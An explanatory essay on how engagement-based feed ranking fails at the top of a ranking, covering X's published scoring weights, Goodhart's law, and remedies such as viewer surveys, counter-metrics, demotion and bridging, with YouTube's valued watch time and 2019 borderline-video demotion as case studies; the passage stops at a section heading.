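# Platform remedies for failing engagement metrics: surveys, counter-metrics, demotion and bridging

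## How engagement stops tracking value at the top of a ranking

Social platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and X show each user a feed, a list of posts or videos that software selects from a much larger pool and ranks. Most large platforms rank mainly by predicted engagement. Engagement is any recorded action on an item, such as a click, like, comment, share or time spent watching. It is easy to record, and it is informative because people mostly click on and share things they like. But it is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of the goal it stands for. Here, that goal is user value, which is how worthwhile a person judges an item, or their time on a platform, to be when they reflect on it.

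People engage with posts they don't value for ordinary reasons. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, a study on Twitter, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) point out that a user may reply to a post out of anger, click on it to find out more, or watch an addictive video out of temptation. Such cases may be concentrated in the tail, the small share of items with the highest engagement scores, which matters because those are the items a ranking system shows. If they were spread evenly across all posts, ranking by engagement would still push good material upward. Since about 2012, platforms have tried to fix the problem by surveying viewers, adding measures of quality, demoting certain material and rewarding posts that opposing camps both approve of.

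### From predictions to a feed

X, formerly Twitter, publishes much of its ranking code, so its feed is a convenient example. The documentation for its May 2026 release describes a model that predicts how likely a user is to engage with each post, and a final score that is a weighted combination of those predictions. A bigger release in August 2026 included the weights, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, but X held back the systems that predict whether a post might break its rules.

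*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walk through the August code, follows one request from start to finish. The system gathers a few thousand candidate posts. For each of them the model makes about sixty separate predictions about this particular viewer: the chance of a like, a reply, a repost, a block, a report, and so on, plus a few amounts such as seconds spent looking. The system multiplies each prediction *p* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

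score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₆₀p₆₀

The system adjusts some scores after computing the sum. For instance, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and a post from an account the viewer does not follow keeps 75%. The system then keeps fifty posts and shows 35 of them, roughly the top one percent of all the posts it considered.

In the August code a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report −234. Take two invented posts. For the first, the model predicts a 10% chance of a like, 2% of a reply and 0.01% of a report, which gives 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.023, or about 0.13. The second is a provocation, with a 4% chance of a like, 6% of a reply and 0.05% of a report. Its score is 0.02 + 0.30 − 0.117, or about 0.20. It wins, with fewer than half the expected likes and five times the expected reports. (The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts, so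 one report does not cancel 468 likes. Reports are rare, and a rare event needs a large weight to register at all.)

People choose these weights, and the weights change. In the formula Twitter published in 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets and a like as much as half a retweet, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. A reply was therefore worth 54 likes, compared with ten in August 2026. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a December 2026 thread by a user called Mick, puts the weight of a like at 0.708 and that of "not interested" at −55.72, down from −43.2 in August. The signals included in the formula also change. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the apparent absence from the 2023 formula of any prediction of how long a user would pause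 on a post, because people pause on trashy material that they would never share. The August 2026 code gives each predicted second of looking a small positive weight of 0.004.

Other platforms work in much the same way. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a day-long workshop with participants from seven large platforms and from universities. It describes the core of a typical ranking system as a weighted sum of engagement predictions, often with hundreds of further terms. Platforms would like to pick the weights that maximize retention, the rate at which users keep coming back, but participants reached no consensus on how to estimate those weights.

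Ranking by engagement increases use. Platforms have tested this with holdouts, in which they keep some users on an older or reduced version of a system to measure a change's effect over months or years. Twitter began one in 2016, leaving some users with a chronological feed, and those users saw about 38% fewer posts a day. This doesn't show that users valued what the ranking showed them, because a person can come back every day to something they regret.

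### Where the proxy breaks

The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. People now call this Goodhart's law and apply it to any measure that becomes a target, which covers several different failures. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four, two of which require only selection by a proxy.

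Regressional Goodhart is the mild form of Goodhart's law. If a proxy equals the goal plus random noise, picking the highest scores also favors items whose noise happened to be high, so the winners turn out worse than they looked, though still better than average. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. The team disappoints anyone who expected the link between height and ability to hold in full, but selecting for height still helped.

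Extremal Goodhart occurs when a proxy tracks its goal in ordinary cases but not in the extreme cases that strong optimization selects. Manheim and Garrabrant trace it to two causes. The proxy may be a simplification that fits the observed range but fits badly outside it, or the relationship between proxy and goal may itself change past a certain point, which they call a change in regime. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it can bear, so measured speed stops predicting damage in the most destructive winds.

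A small invented example shows how hard a change in regime can be to detect. A platform has 10,000 posts. In 9,900 of them, engagement equals value, and both are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The other 100 are provocative posts with an engagement of 12 and a value of −5. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, value equals engagement up to a score of 10, and engagement minus 17 above it.

Across all 10,000 posts, the correlation between engagement and value is 0.84, and selecting on engagement raises average value at first. The average is 4.9 for the whole collection and about 7.3 for the top half, and it peaks near 8.4 when the platform shows roughly the top 17%. Selecting more narrowly than that lowers the average, and the top 1%, which consists entirely of the 100 provocative posts, averages −5.

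Now suppose the platform builds a classifier that finds 70 of the 100 items. The platform demotes those 70, which means it lowers their ranking scores without removing them, and they fall to the bottom of the ranking.

| Posts selected by engagement | Average value, no demotion | Average value, 70 of 100 demoted |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Top half | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Top 10% | 8.1 | 9.1 |
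| Top 1% | −5 | 5.5 |
| Top 0.3% | −5 | −5 |

At the top 1%, the improvement is large, from −5 to about 5.5. But the 30 posts that the classifier missed now hold the 30 highest places, and all of them are bad. A more selective system, such as one with more candidates for the same 35 slots, fails as before, even with the demotion in force.

The correlation is a poor warning sign because it varies with the part of the ranking measured. It falls to 0.26 within the top half of the original ranking and to −0.93 within the top tenth. Demski and Garrabrant make the general point that a proxy's failure may be invisible while optimization is weak and then appear suddenly as optimization gets stronger. A platform that tested its metric on a random sample of posts, or on a crude early version of its ranking, could get a good result and still see the metric fail later.

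Real posts don't fall into two distinct groups, but there is some evidence that engagement stops tracking value at the top of a ranking. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that engagement rises as content nears the limit of what Facebook allows, and an internal Facebook analysis found that the platform's highest-reach posts were worse than average, based on users' own answers.

### The tail of the gap

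How badly the measure fails depends on the gap between the measure and the goal, especially on how often that gap is very large. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyze this with a simple model, M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the gap between them. Most of their results assume that ξ is independent of G. They keep only the top share α of items by M and study the correlation between M and G among those items.

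If both the goal and the gap follow a normal distribution, very large gaps are so rare that the harm is slight. The correlation among the top items shrinks towards zero extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. It stays useful as long as the selected fraction, α, is larger than roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)), where ε is the ratio of the gap's spread to the goal's. For an overall correlation of 0.99, that limit is about one item in fifty billion.

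The result is different when the gap follows a power law. The chance of a value beyond *x* then shrinks only as a power of *x*, so huge values keep turning up, as they do with wealth and city sizes. Suppose the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the density of a gap of size ξ falls as ξ to the power −β. As selection tightens, the average goal first rises, then drops sharply, and ends up where it would have been with no selection. Among the top scores, the correlation between the metric and the goal turns negative. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the strong form of Goodhart's law. In the weak form, further selection is merely useless.

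The reason lies in a peculiarity of power laws: given that the gap exceeds some threshold, its expected excess over the threshold grows in proportion to the threshold. An item with a low goal value needs a bigger gap to clear the bar, and so, having cleared it, overshoots by more. For a high bar *m* and an item of goal value *g*, the expected measure is

m + (m − g)/(β − 2)

which falls as *g* rises. With β = 3.5 and a bar of 2, worthless items that pass score 3.3 on average, and the best possible items only 2.7. The worst items outrank the best ones.

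If the goal also has a power-law tail, the result depends on whether its tail is heavier than that of the gap between measure and goal. If the goal's tail is heavier, the correlation between measure and goal approaches 1 at the top of the ranking. If the gap's tail is heavier, the correlation turns negative again, though in their example only under far more severe selection. Ranking by engagement can therefore find the most valuable content in some cases, but a platform can't tell from the overall correlation which case it is in.

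El-Mhamdi and Hoang turn this into a rough rule for heavy-tailed gaps, which is that the share selected should be no smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation. If ρ is 0.9, the limit is about the top 49%. If ρ is 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, whereas the normal case allowed selection down to one in fifty billion. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule looks cautious in the invented example, where it gives a limit of 64% but the average value kept rising until the top 17%. However, the rule does not strictly apply there, because the gap depends on the value of the post. A feed that shows the top 1% is far past both figures.

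El-Mhamdi and Hoang also built a toy recommender. A simulated user has a fixed underlying taste, but the user's declared preference drifts towards whatever the system has already shown. The measure used to choose between recommenders is accurate except that it underestimates the strength of this drift. Across 100,000 candidate recommenders, the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best recommender scored 56,539 on the goal, while the one ranked first by the measure scored 986. They say this is not compelling evidence about practice. It does show that a feedback loop between a system and its users can produce the dangerous kind of gap even when nobody posts anything provocative.

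Most of this analysis assumes that the gap is independent of the goal, which is doubtful because on a real platform the posts with the biggest gaps may well be the worst posts. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When goal and gap are jointly normal and the goal varies more, they find that the correlation at the top still fades to zero but the goal keeps rising, a case they call "benign". In their heavy-tailed example, large gaps tend to go with low goal values, and selection drives the goal down to its minimum. They call this case "strong", which is a stricter definition than the 2024 paper's negative correlation. The 100 provocative posts satisfy both definitions. They also find, contrary to what the earlier work would suggest, that the goal falls faster when the gap's tail is lighter. In their set-up, a lighter tail makes a large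 gap improbable unless the goal is very low, so each large gap is stronger evidence of a bad item.

None of this measures the tail of the gap on any actual feed. Majka and El-Mhamdi list that among the measurements still needed. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, a paper on general-purpose AI, that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. A platform is in a somewhat better position because it can ask users about the posts at the top of their feeds and find the breaking point afterwards.

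### Where each remedy acts

Surveys can give a ranking a target other than engagement. An item-level survey asks a sample of users about one item they have just seen, such as whether it was worth their time, and the platform trains a model to predict everyone else's answers. If the platform ranked by those predictions instead of engagement, and they were accurate, the 100 provocative posts would fall to the bottom. But a predicted survey answer is also a proxy. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with users' actual answers. Milli and colleagues took a different approach on Twitter. They treated value as a hidden variable, assumed that a user who clicks "See less often" on a tweet does not value it, and used a statistical model to estimate how much evidence of value every other action provides. Retweets were stronger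 evidence than replies, and replies were stronger than clicks.

A counter-metric is a second measure, used alongside engagement, that is meant to worsen when engagement is gained at the expense of quality. The platform can track it separately or include it in the score, where its effect depends on its weight. In the example, a penalty of 1 on each provocative post changes nothing, because those posts still score 11 and ordinary posts score 10. A penalty of 3 lowers the provocative posts to 9 and puts 990 ordinary posts above them. A counter-metric can therefore look useless when the only problem is that its weight is too small.

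Demotion lowers posts that someone has labelled, so it is only as accurate as the labels, as the 30 missed posts show. Bridging-based ranking rewards posts that people who usually disagree with each other both approve of. Suppose each provocative post draws an engagement of 24 from one political camp and 0 from the other, which averages 12. If the platform scores every post by the lower of the two camps' figures, those posts get 0, while a post that both camps like equally keeps its score. Participants in the workshop commonly saw diverse engagement as a sign of quality. But the method would also bury an excellent post that interests only one side, and it would do nothing about junk that everybody clicks on.

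A platform can also select less aggressively. Demski and Garrabrant describe quantilization, which means choosing at random from the top fraction *f* of options instead of taking the top-ranked one. If the average overestimate across all options is *c*, the expected overestimate after selection is at most *c*/*f*. In the example, *c* is 0.17 because one post in a hundred is overrated by 17. Drawing from the top tenth limits the expected overestimate to 1.7, while drawing from the top hundredth allows the full 17. The drawback is that the platform deliberately passes over the posts with the most engagement.

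### Four questions for each remedy

A remedy should be tested against an independent measure of user value. Milli and colleagues declined to judge their method by engagement, since anyone who thinks engagement differs from value can hardly use it to show that value improved. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) shows how engagement might miss a large gain in value. In its model, most users prefer popular items and a few get great value from niche ones. A platform that maximizes engagement never shows the niche items, so it never learns who would love them. A policy that mixes both kinds at first and then adjusts to each user's choices lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises user utility by 53%, in a setting where the platform gives considerable weight to the future. Judged by engagement alone, that policy would look like a slight loss. Some survey results aren't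 independent measures either. Once a platform ranks by predicted answers to a survey question, those answers rise partly because the system is optimizing for them.

The most direct evidence of improvement in the tail would be value measured separately among the highest-scoring items, before and after the change. Averages over everything people post can miss the failure, since in the example the 100 bad posts lower the overall average by only a tenth of a point. A survey of what people saw comes closer, because feeds draw from the top, but Cunningham and colleagues warn that the items users saw are a filtered set. If the ranking already uses both engagement and quality, the correlation between the two among displayed items is weak evidence of their correlation in the whole pool.

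The effect of a ranking change may not last once users and creators adapt. According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms usually decide whether to launch a change using experiments of one to two weeks, and judge a team's work using holdouts of six to twelve months. The results can differ, as when YouTube's 2012 move from clicks to watch time reduced clicks at first and raised retention later. Long holdouts can still miss effects on creators, who respond to a ranking rule once it governs most of their audience. The long-running comparisons with chronological feeds measured effects only on viewers. Manheim and Garrabrant call the creators' response adversarial Goodhart, in which other agents learn the metric and try to influence it for their own goals. X seems to have had this problem with replies. Mick reports that X now labels posts that push people to reply and that, by X's own description,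 predicted replies do not count towards such a post's rank, though he could not confirm that the last switch in the system was on.

Platforms hold the data on how well engagement tracks value, run the experiments and choose which results to publish. Much of what outsiders know comes from company blog posts and leaked documents. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say in a footnote that their paper stalled while one of them worked at Google, because it named YouTube as an example, and that some reviewers there would have accepted the same paragraph about other companies. Published code now shows the weight X puts on a reply, but it doesn't show whether people were glad to have seen the posts that ranked highest.

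## YouTube's viewer surveys and valued watch time

YouTube asks some viewers whether they were glad to have watched a video, so it doesn't have to infer this from behavior alone. It was using their answers in its recommendations by January 2017, after clicks and then time spent watching had each proved misleading.

### From clicks to watch time

Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering who had worked on recommendations for more than a decade, told this history in YouTube's 2021 post *On YouTube's recommendation system*. To illustrate the trouble with clicks, he describes a tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. The fan clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail advertise footage, but it shows someone in a bedroom talking about the match. The fan tries another video, finds the same thing, and keeps clicking until the real footage turns up. A system that counts clicks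 would treat every one of those clicks as a success. YouTube noticed the problem in 2011 and added watch time to its recommendations in 2012.

Views immediately fell by 20%, roughly what one would expect when a system stops optimizing for clicks. The drop doesn't show whether viewers were better or worse off. Goodrow writes that YouTube accepted the loss because it believed delivering value mattered more. Cunningham and colleagues cite his post for the later rise in retention, but the post gives no retention figure.

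A YouTube spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times in 2019 that the company had switched to watch time to reduce clickbait, but critics inside and outside YouTube said the change had rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. Goodrow's milder complaint is that he has sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. Jim McFadden, a YouTube engineer, had noticed the opposite problem. He thought a commencement speech by the writer David Foster Wallace was really good, but found nothing in YouTube's data that would show how much he had liked it.

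### When the surveys began

McFadden told that story to Reuters, and Arab News carried the report in late 2017. According to the report, YouTube had been choosing recommendations since January 2017 using a satisfaction measure derived from a large, ongoing survey. But the spokeswoman in the Los Angeles Times dated the change to 2016. Goodrow's post gives years for clicks and watch time but none for surveys.

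The two dates may describe different steps. The spokeswoman was referring to a general "focus on satisfaction", which YouTube gauged from shares, likes and dislikes as well as surveys. Reuters described the survey-based measure specifically, citing two people who worked on it. January 2017 is therefore the better date for the surveys, though some of the work probably began earlier. The surveys changed which videos people spent time watching, but Reuters reported that YouTube's chief goal was still to maximize viewing time.

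In April 2019 the Los Angeles Times reported that YouTube had introduced two more internal metrics over the previous two years. One was the total time people spent on the site, including time reading and writing comments. The other was "quality watch time", which was supposed to identify videos that did something more constructive than keep people staring at their phones. People familiar with the plans said the metrics influenced recommendations, search results, advertising and payments to creators. YouTube had not yet settled how quality watch time should work, and it declined to comment.

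YouTube has not confirmed that quality watch time was an early name for valued watch time, the measure Goodrow described two years later, and the descriptions differ. Valued watch time, as Goodrow defines it, depends on viewers' own ratings. The 2019 report described an attempt to use software and employees to decide which videos were "responsible", a judgment that viewers might not share.

### From a star rating to valued watch time

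YouTube surveys viewers about videos they have recently watched. In 2017 it was surveying nearly 10% of its users. One version of the question asked whether a video from the past week was "one of the best", "great", "about average", "poor" or "one of the worst".

*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail about surveys on a large, unnamed platform. The platform is almost certainly YouTube, because most of the researchers worked at Google and *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 version of the paper to explain the metric that YouTube's ranking system tries to raise. The platform surveys all users at a uniform rate, asking about an item drawn from each person's recent history. Users answer about 2% of the surveys, and the platform has about one rating for every few thousand recorded actions, such as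 clicks and watches.

According to Goodrow, viewers rate a video from one to five stars. YouTube then asks those who give one or two stars what was wrong, and those who give four or five what was good, for instance whether the video was inspirational or meaningful. Only time spent on videos with four or five stars counts as valued watch time. If someone watches a 10-minute video and gives it five stars, a 30-minute video and gives it three, and a 20-minute video and gives it four, the total is 60 minutes of watch time and 30 minutes of valued watch time.

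YouTube trains a model on these answers to predict how other viewers would answer. It compares the model's predictions with answers kept out of the training data, which is a sound way to check whether the model has merely memorized its examples. This test can't show what people who ignore surveys think, because the held-back answers also come from people who responded.

Christakopoulou and colleagues built such a model. It predicts the probability that a viewer would give an item four or five stars, using the viewer's history, the context, the item, its creator and the time spent on it. Most answers in their data were high, possibly because people are more willing to answer when they loved something, so a model could do well by predicting that everyone is satisfied with everything. They therefore gave each answer of three stars or fewer three to five times as much weight in training. Afterwards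 they adjusted the predictions to match the real proportion of high and low answers among people who responded. If satisfied viewers answer more often, the adjusted model will still overestimate everyone else's satisfaction.

Their data also show why a platform would go to this trouble. They compared more than two million ratings with the share of each item that the viewer had completed. Higher ratings went with higher completion on average, but people who completed the same share of an item often gave it very different ratings. Time spent also predicted the rating less well than the identity of the item did.

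They also found, less encouragingly, that a model given only data about the viewer and the context predicted ratings as well as one given only data about the item and the time spent on it. Some of the first model's accuracy probably comes from useful information about mood and taste. But some may come from certain people giving high ratings to nearly everything, which doesn't help in deciding which of two videos to show one of them, so a model can look accurate across all viewers and be much worse at ranking videos for any one of them.

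### How a prediction affects the ranking

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that recommended videos beside the one a viewer was watching. Like X's system, it collected candidates, in this case a few hundred, and used a neural network to make several predictions about each. Some predictions were about engagement, such as whether the viewer would click and how long they would watch. Others were about what the paper calls satisfaction, such as whether the viewer would like the video, dismiss it or rate it highly.

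These objectives can conflict, and training one network to predict all of them can make some of the predictions worse. Zhao and colleagues therefore divided part of the network into "experts" that could each specialize in different aspects of the data, and the network learned how much weight to give each expert for each objective. They also added a small separate network to estimate how much of a video's success came from its position on the page. Without that correction, the system would learn to treat whatever it had placed at the top as what people wanted.

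The system then combined the predictions into one score by what the paper calls weighted multiplication, with weights that engineers tuned by hand. The paper gives no formula, but a natural reading is

score = p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × … × pₖ^wₖ

with *p* and *w* as in X's formula. In X's weighted sum, a large engagement term can make up for a low prediction of satisfaction. In a product, a low prediction reduces the whole score. The size of the reduction still depends on the weight. Suppose one video has an engagement prediction of 10 and a satisfaction prediction of 0.1, and another has 5 and 0.8. If both weights are 1, the scores are 1 and 4, so the satisfying video wins easily. If the weight on satisfaction is 0.1, they are 7.9 and 4.9, and the unsatisfying video wins. YouTube did not publish the weights.

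By 2024 YouTube had replaced the formula with a small neural network that learns how to combine the predictions. Wu and colleagues report that it went live first on the page where people watch videos, and later on the homepage and in Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. Engineers now choose a reward instead of a weight for each prediction, and the network learns which rankings earn the most reward over time. The main reward is satisfaction with the videos watched, subject to limits on how far certain secondary objectives may fall. The paper doesn't name those objectives.

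For each video, the network estimates the future reward if the viewer clicks on it, and subtracts the future reward if the viewer leaves the page without clicking on anything. Someone who leaves may soon find another video through search or the homepage, so without the subtraction the watch page gets credit for viewing that would have happened anyway. When the engineers removed the subtraction, the satisfaction metric for recommendations on the watch page rose by 0.2%, but the metric for YouTube as a whole fell by 0.46%.

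In tests lasting about a week, the first version of the network raised the main metric by 0.21% over the old formula, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04% to 0.38%. A better model of how people scan a list of videos added another 0.66%. Both the old and new systems were designed to satisfy viewers, and the new one was better at raising the metric that stood for satisfaction. Wu and colleagues don't report whether viewers' actual ratings also rose.

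### What happened when predicted ratings entered the reward

The experiment by Christakopoulou and colleagues comes closer to testing the surveys themselves. They first reported it in a 2021 workshop paper, *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*. They changed one of the programs that select candidates for ranking. It learned to maximize engagement alone for the control group, and engagement multiplied by the predicted probability of a four- or five-star rating for the treatment group. The experiment ran for more than a month on a fixed set of users.

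Simply multiplying engagement by the predicted probability of a high rating reduced engagement with unsatisfying items but did not significantly increase engagement with satisfying ones. The reason may be that a long video can still outscore a shorter, more satisfying one. In an invented example where engagement is minutes watched, an hour-long video with a 50% chance of a high rating gets a reward of 60 × 0.5 = 30, while a 20-minute video with a 95% chance gets only 19. The version that worked best gave no reward to items whose predicted probability was below 0.75, so the hour-long video would get nothing.

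| Outcome | Change in the treatment group | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied engagement | +0.23% | Predicted ratings and recorded engagement |
| Unsatisfying engagement | −0.93% | Predicted ratings and recorded engagement |
| Five-star ratings | +0.48% | Viewers' answers |
| One- and two-star ratings | −1.89% | Viewers' answers |
| Likes | +0.53% | Recorded actions |
| Dislikes | −1.11% | Recorded actions |
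| Dismissals | −3.03% | Recorded actions |

The researchers treat satisfied engagement as their main result because real survey answers are so scarce. They calculated it with a second prediction model, which had a different design and used different information from the one in the reward. These differences protect against some shared errors, but both models predict survey answers, so both could make the same mistake if dissatisfied people tend not to respond. The researchers call the second model's scores "ground truth", which overstates their reliability.

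The star ratings and recorded actions are better evidence. The ratings came from viewers, although the paper gives no margin of error for them. The model that predicted satisfaction did not use likes, dislikes or dismissals, and all three improved significantly. Viewers probably got slightly better recommendations. The small effects don't show that surveys matter little, because the experiment changed only one of several sources of candidates and not the final ranking stage, which may already have been using survey predictions for both groups.

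The experiment can't show whether the improvement reached the items with the highest scores. The treatment produced more nominations with a predicted satisfaction of 0.9 or above, and fewer below that, but those scores came from the second model. The researchers didn't report how viewers actually rated the items in that top group.

### A predicted rating is also a proxy

Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe raised several general problems with item-level surveys. Answers depend heavily on wording. Participants had often seen answers differ greatly between whether a post makes you angry and whether it would make people angry, or between whether you like a post and whether it is good for the world. Platforms also try different wordings until the answers agree with the quality measures they already use, so this agreement is not independent evidence that those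 measures are right.

Several participants said it was hard to get anything but a four or a five on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is an easy standard to meet, and a question that nearly every item passes can't separate good items from excellent ones. YouTube seems to have had this problem. A survey from about 2018 offered the answers "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". Four of the five are favorable, which spreads satisfied viewers across more of the scale. The second-best answer was "great" in the 2017 version and "extremely good" in this one, so if only the top two answers counted as valued, different videos would qualify under each wording.

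Predictions add another source of error. One unnamed platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the predictions accounted for about 4% of the variation in the answers. Some of the rest is noise that no model could predict, because the same person might rate the same video differently on another day. Even a weak prediction is useful, though. If predictions and answers followed a joint normal distribution, the top 1% of items by prediction would get answers averaging about half a standard deviation above the mean, compared with 2.7 standard deviations for a perfect predictor.

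That calculation assumes the relationship holds even at the highest scores, and it may not. Participants reported that the same model could perform differently on different kinds of content, such as cats and politics. Suppose a model scores 10,000 videos and its predictions are right on average for 9,900 of them. It gives the other 100 its highest scores, a 98% chance of four or five stars, when only 40% of viewers would rate them that highly. Across all 10,000 videos, the model overestimates satisfaction by less than 0.6 of a percentage point, so the problem would be hard to detect by checking predictions against held-back answers spread evenly across the videos. But a system that shows the top 1% would show only those 100 videos. This is the same extremal Goodhart failure that surveys were meant to fix, with predicted ratings in place of predicted clicks.

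But surveys ask about videos people have watched, so once the overrated videos fill the recommendations, viewers will start giving them bad ratings. In the experiment by Christakopoulou and colleagues, the models learned continuously from data less than a day old, so they should correct errors on widely watched videos fairly quickly. Errors on videos with small audiences may last much longer, because at a 2% response rate such a video may collect no ratings.

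A predicted probability can't be wrong by more than 1, but multiplying it by watch time makes large errors more likely, because the same error in probability becomes a larger error in minutes on a long video. If the model predicts an 80% chance of a high rating when the true chance is 40%, it overstates the valued watch time of a three-minute clip by 1.2 minutes and that of a three-hour stream by 72 minutes. A system that ranked only by predicted valued watch time would favor long videos whose chance of a high rating was overestimated. YouTube may correct for length, but it has not published the exact formula.

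New survey responses also don't help if the question misses what matters. Goodrow might give four stars to every video in his late night of random viewing and still regret the evening as a whole, given what he could have done instead. YouTube has also used broader surveys that could catch some of what ratings of single videos miss. In 2023, it asked viewers whether their homepages had too much clickbait or too few new topics. However, Cunningham and colleagues report that most ranking changes affect people's overall satisfaction with a platform too little to detect, even in large experiments.

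Item-level surveys still have an advantage over engagement metrics. A small minority of users does much of the clicking and commenting, and people can try to game those signals. Surveys are harder to manipulate when the platform randomly chooses whom to ask and what to ask about. Some platforms at the workshop said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, while other survey questions had not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence about this link.

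### What YouTube has published

YouTube's public explanations have become less specific. In January 2022, its page about recommendations defined valued watch time in full, including the star scale, the four-star cut-off and the model that predicts how other viewers would answer. By June 2026, the page, *Recommendations*, no longer used the term "valued watchtime" and mentioned "satisfaction surveys" only as one kind of feedback, alongside viewing behavior, likes, dislikes and subscriptions.

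The company's other recent statements are about as general. In 2025 Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, said in an interview that the company wanted to understand how viewers feel about the time they spend, and that it used likes, dislikes and survey responses to find out. Search Engine Journal's *How YouTube's Recommendation System Works In 2025* (2025) quotes him at length, but he doesn't say how much weight each signal gets. A YouTube help page online in February 2026 says the system aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". Neither source explains what happens when those two goals conflict.

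YouTube still uses valued watch time as a metric. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models*, report live tests in which they trained YouTube's prediction models on additional tasks, such as predicting whether a viewer would both save and share a video. A typical test had tens of millions of users in each group. Valued watch time rose by 0.19% with a change to the notification system, by 0.05% with each of two changes to the homepage, and by 0.08% with a change to the watch page, where recommendations appear beside a playing video. Impressions of low-quality videos fell in all the homepage and watch-page tests. The researchers chose which metrics to report, and one homepage test has no figure for valued watch time. They also did not disclose the exact definitions and warned that the reported figures may be for variants of the metrics they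 name.

None of these tests compares recommendations that use surveys with recommendations that don't. YouTube has described the method in some detail and shown that better engineering can increase valued watch time. These sources don't give the weight of a predicted rating, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, or results from a long holdout without surveys. There may be no single weight, because Goodrow writes that the importance of each signal varies from viewer to viewer. For example, the system gives less weight to shares from someone who shares everything, including videos they rate one star. YouTube could still measure the average effect.

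### Satisfied by something false

YouTube has acknowledged from the start that viewers may report satisfaction with videos that make false claims. Reuters pointed out in 2017 that if a viewer called a video about a faked moon landing one of the best of the week, the system would recommend it and similar videos more widely. Goodrow said he would love the satisfaction measure to push such videos down, "but people will report satisfaction on quite a variety of things". His 2021 post makes the same point about videos claiming that the Earth is flat.

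Better predictions wouldn't solve this problem and could make it worse. Goodrow writes that, according to surveys, only a very small portion of viewers find borderline content satisfying. But a recommendation system shows different people different videos, so the more accurately it predicts ratings, the better it can find the few people who would give a flat-earth video five stars.

Whether this is a failure of the survey depends on its purpose. If it is meant to measure value to the user, a convinced believer's five stars may be accurate. The believer might take them back on learning that the video was false, but a survey sent within a week will seldom catch that change of mind. The video may also harm people other than the viewer, and they aren't surveyed. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer who became a critic of the company, told Reuters that users were not asking YouTube to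 optimize for truth. Since 2019, YouTube has let other people's judgment override the ratings by demoting borderline videos, even for viewers who might have given them five stars.

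## YouTube's demotion of borderline videos from 2019

On January 25, 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or that "could misinform users in harmful ways". Its examples were videos that promote a phony miracle cure for a serious illness, claim the Earth is flat, or make blatantly false claims about events such as the September 11 attacks. In later posts, YouTube tends to call both kinds borderline content. The company expected the change to affect less than one percent of its videos and started with a very small set in the United States.

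Viewers' ratings were a poor way to find these videos. A viewer can tell at once whether a joke is funny, but not whether the cure in a video works. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by engagement*, writes that people often rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time". In his experience, answers to most questions of this kind are closely correlated with engagement and often negatively correlated with objective measures of quality. Asking more viewers wouldn't help much, because most of them would lack the same information, so YouTube needed judgments from people who had checked the claims.

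### From evaluators to the ranking

The process starts with external evaluators, who judge videos against public guidelines. According to Goodrow's 2021 post for YouTube, they consider whether a video is inaccurate, misleading, insensitive or intolerant, and whether it could cause harm. YouTube's December 2019 post *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* says that each evaluated video gets up to nine opinions and that certified experts help with some subjects, such as doctors for videos about specific medical treatments. YouTube combines the evaluators' answers into a score for how likely the video is to be borderline or to contain harmful misinformation.

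Evaluators can watch only a tiny part of what people upload, so YouTube trains a classifier to predict their consensus and applies it to every video. By late 2019 YouTube was running its models on hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day. If the classifier marks a video as borderline, YouTube ranks it lower in recommendations. The video stays online, it can appear in search results, and YouTube may still recommend it to the channel's subscribers.

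Evaluators also judge how authoritative a video is, using criteria such as the expertise the subject requires and the reputation of the speaker and the channel. On news and information topics, a higher score moves a video up. A borderline video about vaccines therefore ranks lower both because it is demoted and because more authoritative videos are promoted.

YouTube's posts don't give the size of the penalty or the classifier's error rate. If the penalty is small, a video with very high predicted engagement could still reach the top of someone's recommendations.

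### The 70% figure

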